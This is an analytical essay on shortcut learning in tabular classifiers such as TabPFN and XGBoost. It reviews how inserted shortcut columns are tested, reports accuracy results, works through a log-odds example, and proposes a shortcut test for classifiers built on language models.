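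Hu and Ghelichi offer attention and SHAP values as evidence of how TabPFN stays accurate among noisy columns, and both were higher for the informative columns. But a shortcut column is also informative in the training data. A model that relied on the clinic code would look just as good on both measures, because neither reflects whether a column's link to the label will last.

Measures of importance also disagree about which columns matter. Cheng and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP, two kinds of correlation and mutual information. SHAP had the lowest agreement score of the four, a Kendall's τ of 0.49, which means putting about three pairs of columns in four in the same order. They consider this high agreement, and it is enough for a rough ranking but not to rule out a problem with a particular column.

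### Inserting a shortcut column

The direct test is to insert a column that predicts the label in training and then stops doing so. Lee and colleagues built theirs as follows:

1. For each training row, copy the true class with a fixed probability: 60, 70, 80, 90, 95 or 100%. Otherwise pick one of the other classes at random.
2. Number the classes from 0 upwards and divide by the largest number, so that the column runs from 0 to 1.
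3. Multiply the column by 0.5, 1 or 2.
4. For each test row, pick a class at random, whatever the true class is, and convert it to a number in the same way.

The column takes the same values in training and testing, so it doesn't look unusual, even though it is no longer correlated with the label at test time.

The same agreement percentage makes a stronger shortcut on a table with more classes. With two classes, 60% agreement is barely better than chance. With ten equally common classes, 60% agreement means that a row whose shortcut points to class 3 is 13.5 times as likely to belong to class 3 as to any other given class. Two classes would need 93% agreement to reach the same ratio. An average over tables with different numbers of classes therefore mixes weak shortcuts with strong ones.

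The way classes are numbered may also make the shortcut easier for trees to use than for linear models. When there are more than two classes, the middle ones lie between the others on a single line. A decision tree can isolate a middle class with two cuts, but a linear model, with one weight per class, can't do so as easily.

Results are averages over 16 tables. The worst case is 100% agreement at a scale of 2. Lower instability is better.

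| Classifier | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, worst case | Change (points) | Instability, irrelevant columns | Instability, shortcut column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table2Image | 0.876 | 0.721 | −15.5 | 0.114 | 0.190 |
| MLP | 0.868 | 0.718 | −15.0 | 0.127 | 0.197 |
| Support vector machine | 0.833 | 0.672 | −16.1 | 0.081 | 0.288 |
| TabTransformer | 0.837 | 0.646 | −19.1 | 0.138 | 0.267 |
| XGBoost | 0.843 | 0.460 | −38.3 | 0.081 | 0.309 |

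XGBoost and the support vector machine gave the steadiest predictions with irrelevant columns and the least steady ones with a shortcut. This reversal is expected because each draw gives the test rows new random shortcut values, and a classifier that relies on the shortcut changes its prediction when the value changes. On a two-class table, the predictions of a classifier that relied only on the shortcut would differ between two draws on half the rows.

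XGBoost probably fell furthest because each split in a tree uses the single best column. Once a column separates the classes perfectly, the other columns can't improve on it. An MLP combines all the columns at once, and its training may end before one of them dominates. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The scale of 2 is unlikely to have contributed to the drop, because a tree uses only the order of a column's values, and multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change that order.

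AUC makes the collapse look milder. XGBoost's worst-case AUC was 0.701, but a classifier can score about that high even when the shortcut decides every prediction. Suppose that happens on a two-class table, and the original columns only rank patients who share a shortcut value. Half of the sick-healthy pairs share a value, and on those the classifier would keep XGBoost's original AUC of 0.928. On the other half it would do no better than chance. Its overall AUC would be 0.71, with an accuracy of 50%. Any shortcut test should therefore report accuracy as well.

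Averaging the height of the curve loses even more information. The average was 0.797 for XGBoost and 0.853 for Table2Image, a gap of less than 6 points, while the worst-case gap was 26 points. The paper's formula averages over 0 to 100% agreement, but the weakest shortcut tested had 60% agreement. More than half of the average's weight therefore falls on a range that was never tested and where shortcuts should do little harm.

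As with irrelevant columns, Table2Image stayed ahead of the MLP only because it started higher. When Lee and colleagues removed the part of Table2Image that generates its image-like grids, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on the original tables and by about 0.9 points on the shortcut average, so the grids seem to improve accuracy in general rather than reduce reliance on shortcuts.

### Where the scale setting comes from

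The scale setting comes from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes a signal's predictivity, or how often it points to the right class, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. The paper asks whether a network would prefer an easy signal to a more accurate one.

The experiments used generated tables with two hidden signals spread across 100 input columns. The core signal predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. The shortcut was correct less often but had larger values, in some experiments 64 times as large. Repeating a signal in several columns has a similar effect to enlarging its values, so adding copies of a shortcut column should also make the shortcut easier for a classifier to pick up.

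Their measure of shortcut bias is how much more closely a classifier's decisions follow the shortcut than the core signal, minus the same quantity for the best possible classifier on the training distribution. A classifier with zero bias relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the data justify, so it may still use the shortcut.

Linear networks had little bias toward more available signals. Networks with a non-linear hidden layer relied more on whichever of two equally accurate signals was more available, and when the shortcut was large enough, they relied more on it even though it was less accurate. Deeper networks were more biased. Image classifiers also relied on backgrounds more than the best possible classifier would, so the effect isn't confined to artificial tables.

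For a very wide network with one hidden layer of a common type (ReLU), Hermann and colleagues derive which signal has more influence. It is the one with the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the scale and μ is the distance of each class average from the midpoint, in standard deviations. A signal that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The weaker signal therefore has more influence once its scale is about 1.24 times that of the stronger one. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the preference, not its size.

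By this standard, Lee and colleagues' scales of 0.5 to 2 are a mild test for neural networks. Their MLP resisted the shortcut better than XGBoost did, but this doesn't contradict the theory, because Hermann and colleagues compare networks with each other and with the best possible classifier, not with trees.

### A worked example

Suppose half the patients in a table are sick. An original column indicates the right diagnosis 80% of the time, and the experimenter inserts a shortcut that agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of training rows. The two make their errors independently. Out of 1,000 patients, they should be right this often:

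| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 760 | 400 |
| Only the shortcut right | 190 | 100 |
| Only the original column right | 40 | 400 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 100 |

The two columns differ for 230 training patients, and the shortcut is correct for 190 of them. The best rule on the training data is therefore to always follow the shortcut. This rule scores 95% in training and 50% at test, where the shortcut is random.

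Log-odds give the same answer and extend to more columns. A signal's log-odds are the natural logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong, which is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the shortcut and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for the original column. The log-odds of independent signals add, with a minus sign for signals that point the other way. Since 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the prediction follows the shortcut whenever the two columns disagree.

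If the shortcut agrees with only 70% of training labels, its log-odds are 0.85. The best rule then follows the original column whenever the two disagree, and accuracy stays at 80% in training and at test. When agreement rises just above 80%, the point where the two columns are equally accurate in training, the best rule follows the shortcut instead, and its test accuracy drops by 30 points.

Even the 70% shortcut makes the predicted probabilities wrong, though it doesn't change the predicted diagnoses. When the two columns agree, the best estimate from the training data is a 90% chance that the original column is right. When they disagree, it is 63%. At test, the original column is right 80% of the time in both cases. The error matters to a hospital that treats only patients above a certain risk.

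Real tables have more than one useful column, which makes the collapse less severe. If three independent columns are each right 80% of the time, their combined log-odds are 4.16 when they all agree, which is enough to outweigh the 95% shortcut. When they disagree, the best rule follows the shortcut. This rule scores 97% in training and 75% at test, compared with 90% for the three columns without the shortcut.

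More training rows make this kind of error worse. If a column has matched all 8 labels, a common cautious estimate of its accuracy is 9/10, which gives log-odds of 2.2. After 1,000 matches, the estimate is 1,001/1,002 and the log-odds are 6.9.

### Whether a collapse is the model's fault

In the example, the classifier that falls from 95% to 50% made the best use of misleading training data. No algorithm could do better from the training rows alone, because the same rows are compatible with another hospital where the 95% column keeps working and the 80% column fails. A classifier that avoided the 95% column would do well in the first hospital but score 50% in the second.

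A collapse can still be partly due to the model. A fair standard is the best rule for the training distribution, which Hermann and colleagues use. A classifier that drops to 60% with the 70% shortcut, where the best rule keeps 80%, has relied on the shortcut more than the data justified. One that keeps 70% with the 95% shortcut has relied on it less than the data justified. Relying less on a strong column helps in this test, but it would reduce accuracy wherever a single strong column is reliable. The MLP's 72% under a perfect shortcut probably reflects this tendency rather than an ability to detect shortcuts.

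The best rule for a real table is unknown, but as a substitute, a sweep can include a test where the shortcut column keeps its link to the label. This shows how much the classifier gains when the shortcut works. If a classifier gains 10 points when the shortcut works and loses 30 when it breaks, the hospital can decide whether the gain justifies the risk.

It is more reasonable to fault a model for using a shortcut when it had other information suggesting that the shortcut was unreliable. If the training rows come from several clinics, the shortcut's correlation with the label may vary between them, and an algorithm that ignores this variation fails to use that evidence. Column names can also provide evidence. A doctor would hesitate to diagnose heart disease from a clinic code, however well it fitted the records, and a language model that reads the column name could likewise give the code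 less weight. XGBoost uses only the numbers, so whoever prepared the table is responsible for avoiding the shortcut.

### Tests on tabular foundation models

There is good reason to expect TabPFN and its relatives to follow shortcuts. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models learn from synthetic tasks in which the labelled rows and the test rows come from the same process. Pretraining therefore rewards using whatever predicts the label in the labelled rows to predict it in the test rows. Across the paper's 14 datasets, a version of TabPFN pretrained on processes that change over time didn't close the accuracy gap under shifted data, and it did measurably worse on three.

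Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, ran a shortcut test on TabPFN and concluded that it is robust to spurious correlations. They inserted a column that averages 1 for positive training rows and 0 for negative ones, with random variation around both. At test, the average for positive rows becomes −1, while the average for negative rows stays at 0. These are the accuracies after that change:

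| Table | TabPFN | Random forest | MLP | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Bank | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Adult | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Law | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

TabPFN has a large advantage only on Heart. On Adult, all four classifiers are within three points of one another. On Bank, TabPFN and the random forest were already 99% accurate without the inserted column, so the shortcut could add almost nothing to their accuracy. On Law, TabPFN did about as badly as logistic regression.

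The paper links the Law result to imbalance in the sensitive attributes and the labels. The design may explain much of it, because only the positive rows change, so the scores depend on the share of positive rows as well as on reliance. A classifier that follows the shortcut will get most of the table wrong if nine rows in ten are positive, but if only one in ten is, it can get every positive row wrong and still be 90% accurate.

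The test also pushes values towards the edge of what the classifiers saw in training. Under the training pattern, a value of −1 is strong evidence that a row is negative, with odds of about 400 to 1 if the stated spread of 0.5 is a standard deviation and 20 to 1 if it is a variance. Logistic regression uses the full strength of that evidence. A tree treats −1 like any other value below its lowest cut point, which limits the harm to its predictions. Lee and colleagues' design avoids this problem because its test values stay within the training range.

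TabPFN's result on Heart would be impressive if it held up, but it should be checked for overlap between the labelled and test rows. On the original table of 303 patients, TabPFN was 96% accurate and a fine-tuned version 99%, which is remarkably high for a diagnosis from 13 measurements. If some patients appeared in both sets of rows, the model could have matched them on their other columns and had little use for the shortcut. Repeating the test with a split verified to have no overlap would settle this.

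A model's response to shortcuts depends on its pretraining, so changing the pretraining may reduce its reliance on them. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) found that conventional training for in-context learning leaves a model susceptible to spurious features. They then trained a model on a diverse set of synthetic tasks, and it generalised to tasks it had not seen. They trained their own models, so their results don't show how an existing tabular model would behave.

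*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers nine existing models under natural distribution shifts, such as a change of region in voting data. Such a shift can alter many columns at once, so a loss of accuracy can't be traced to one shortcut.

### The missing test on language models

No published study appears to have run a shortcut-column test on a classifier built on a language model. The closest is Garnelo and Czarnecki's reading test, which left the answer column intact in the test rows. The result therefore shows that Claude Opus 4.6 can follow a column that always gives the right answer, but not what happens when the column no longer does.

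Randomising the column in the test rows would turn their experiment into a shortcut test with almost no extra work. With eight labelled patients, a column with 95% agreement matches every label in 66% of samples, and a genuine signal with 80% agreement does so in 17%. A 95% shortcut is therefore hard to distinguish from a perfect one with so few patients, so testing the lower agreement levels would require more labelled rows.

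The same shortcut should appear under at least two names, such as "clinic code" and "feature_012". If the model relies on the column less when it is called "clinic code", its general knowledge is giving it some protection against the shortcut that XGBoost and TabPFN lack. Testing a third name, such as "chest pain score", would show whether a plausible name removes that protection.
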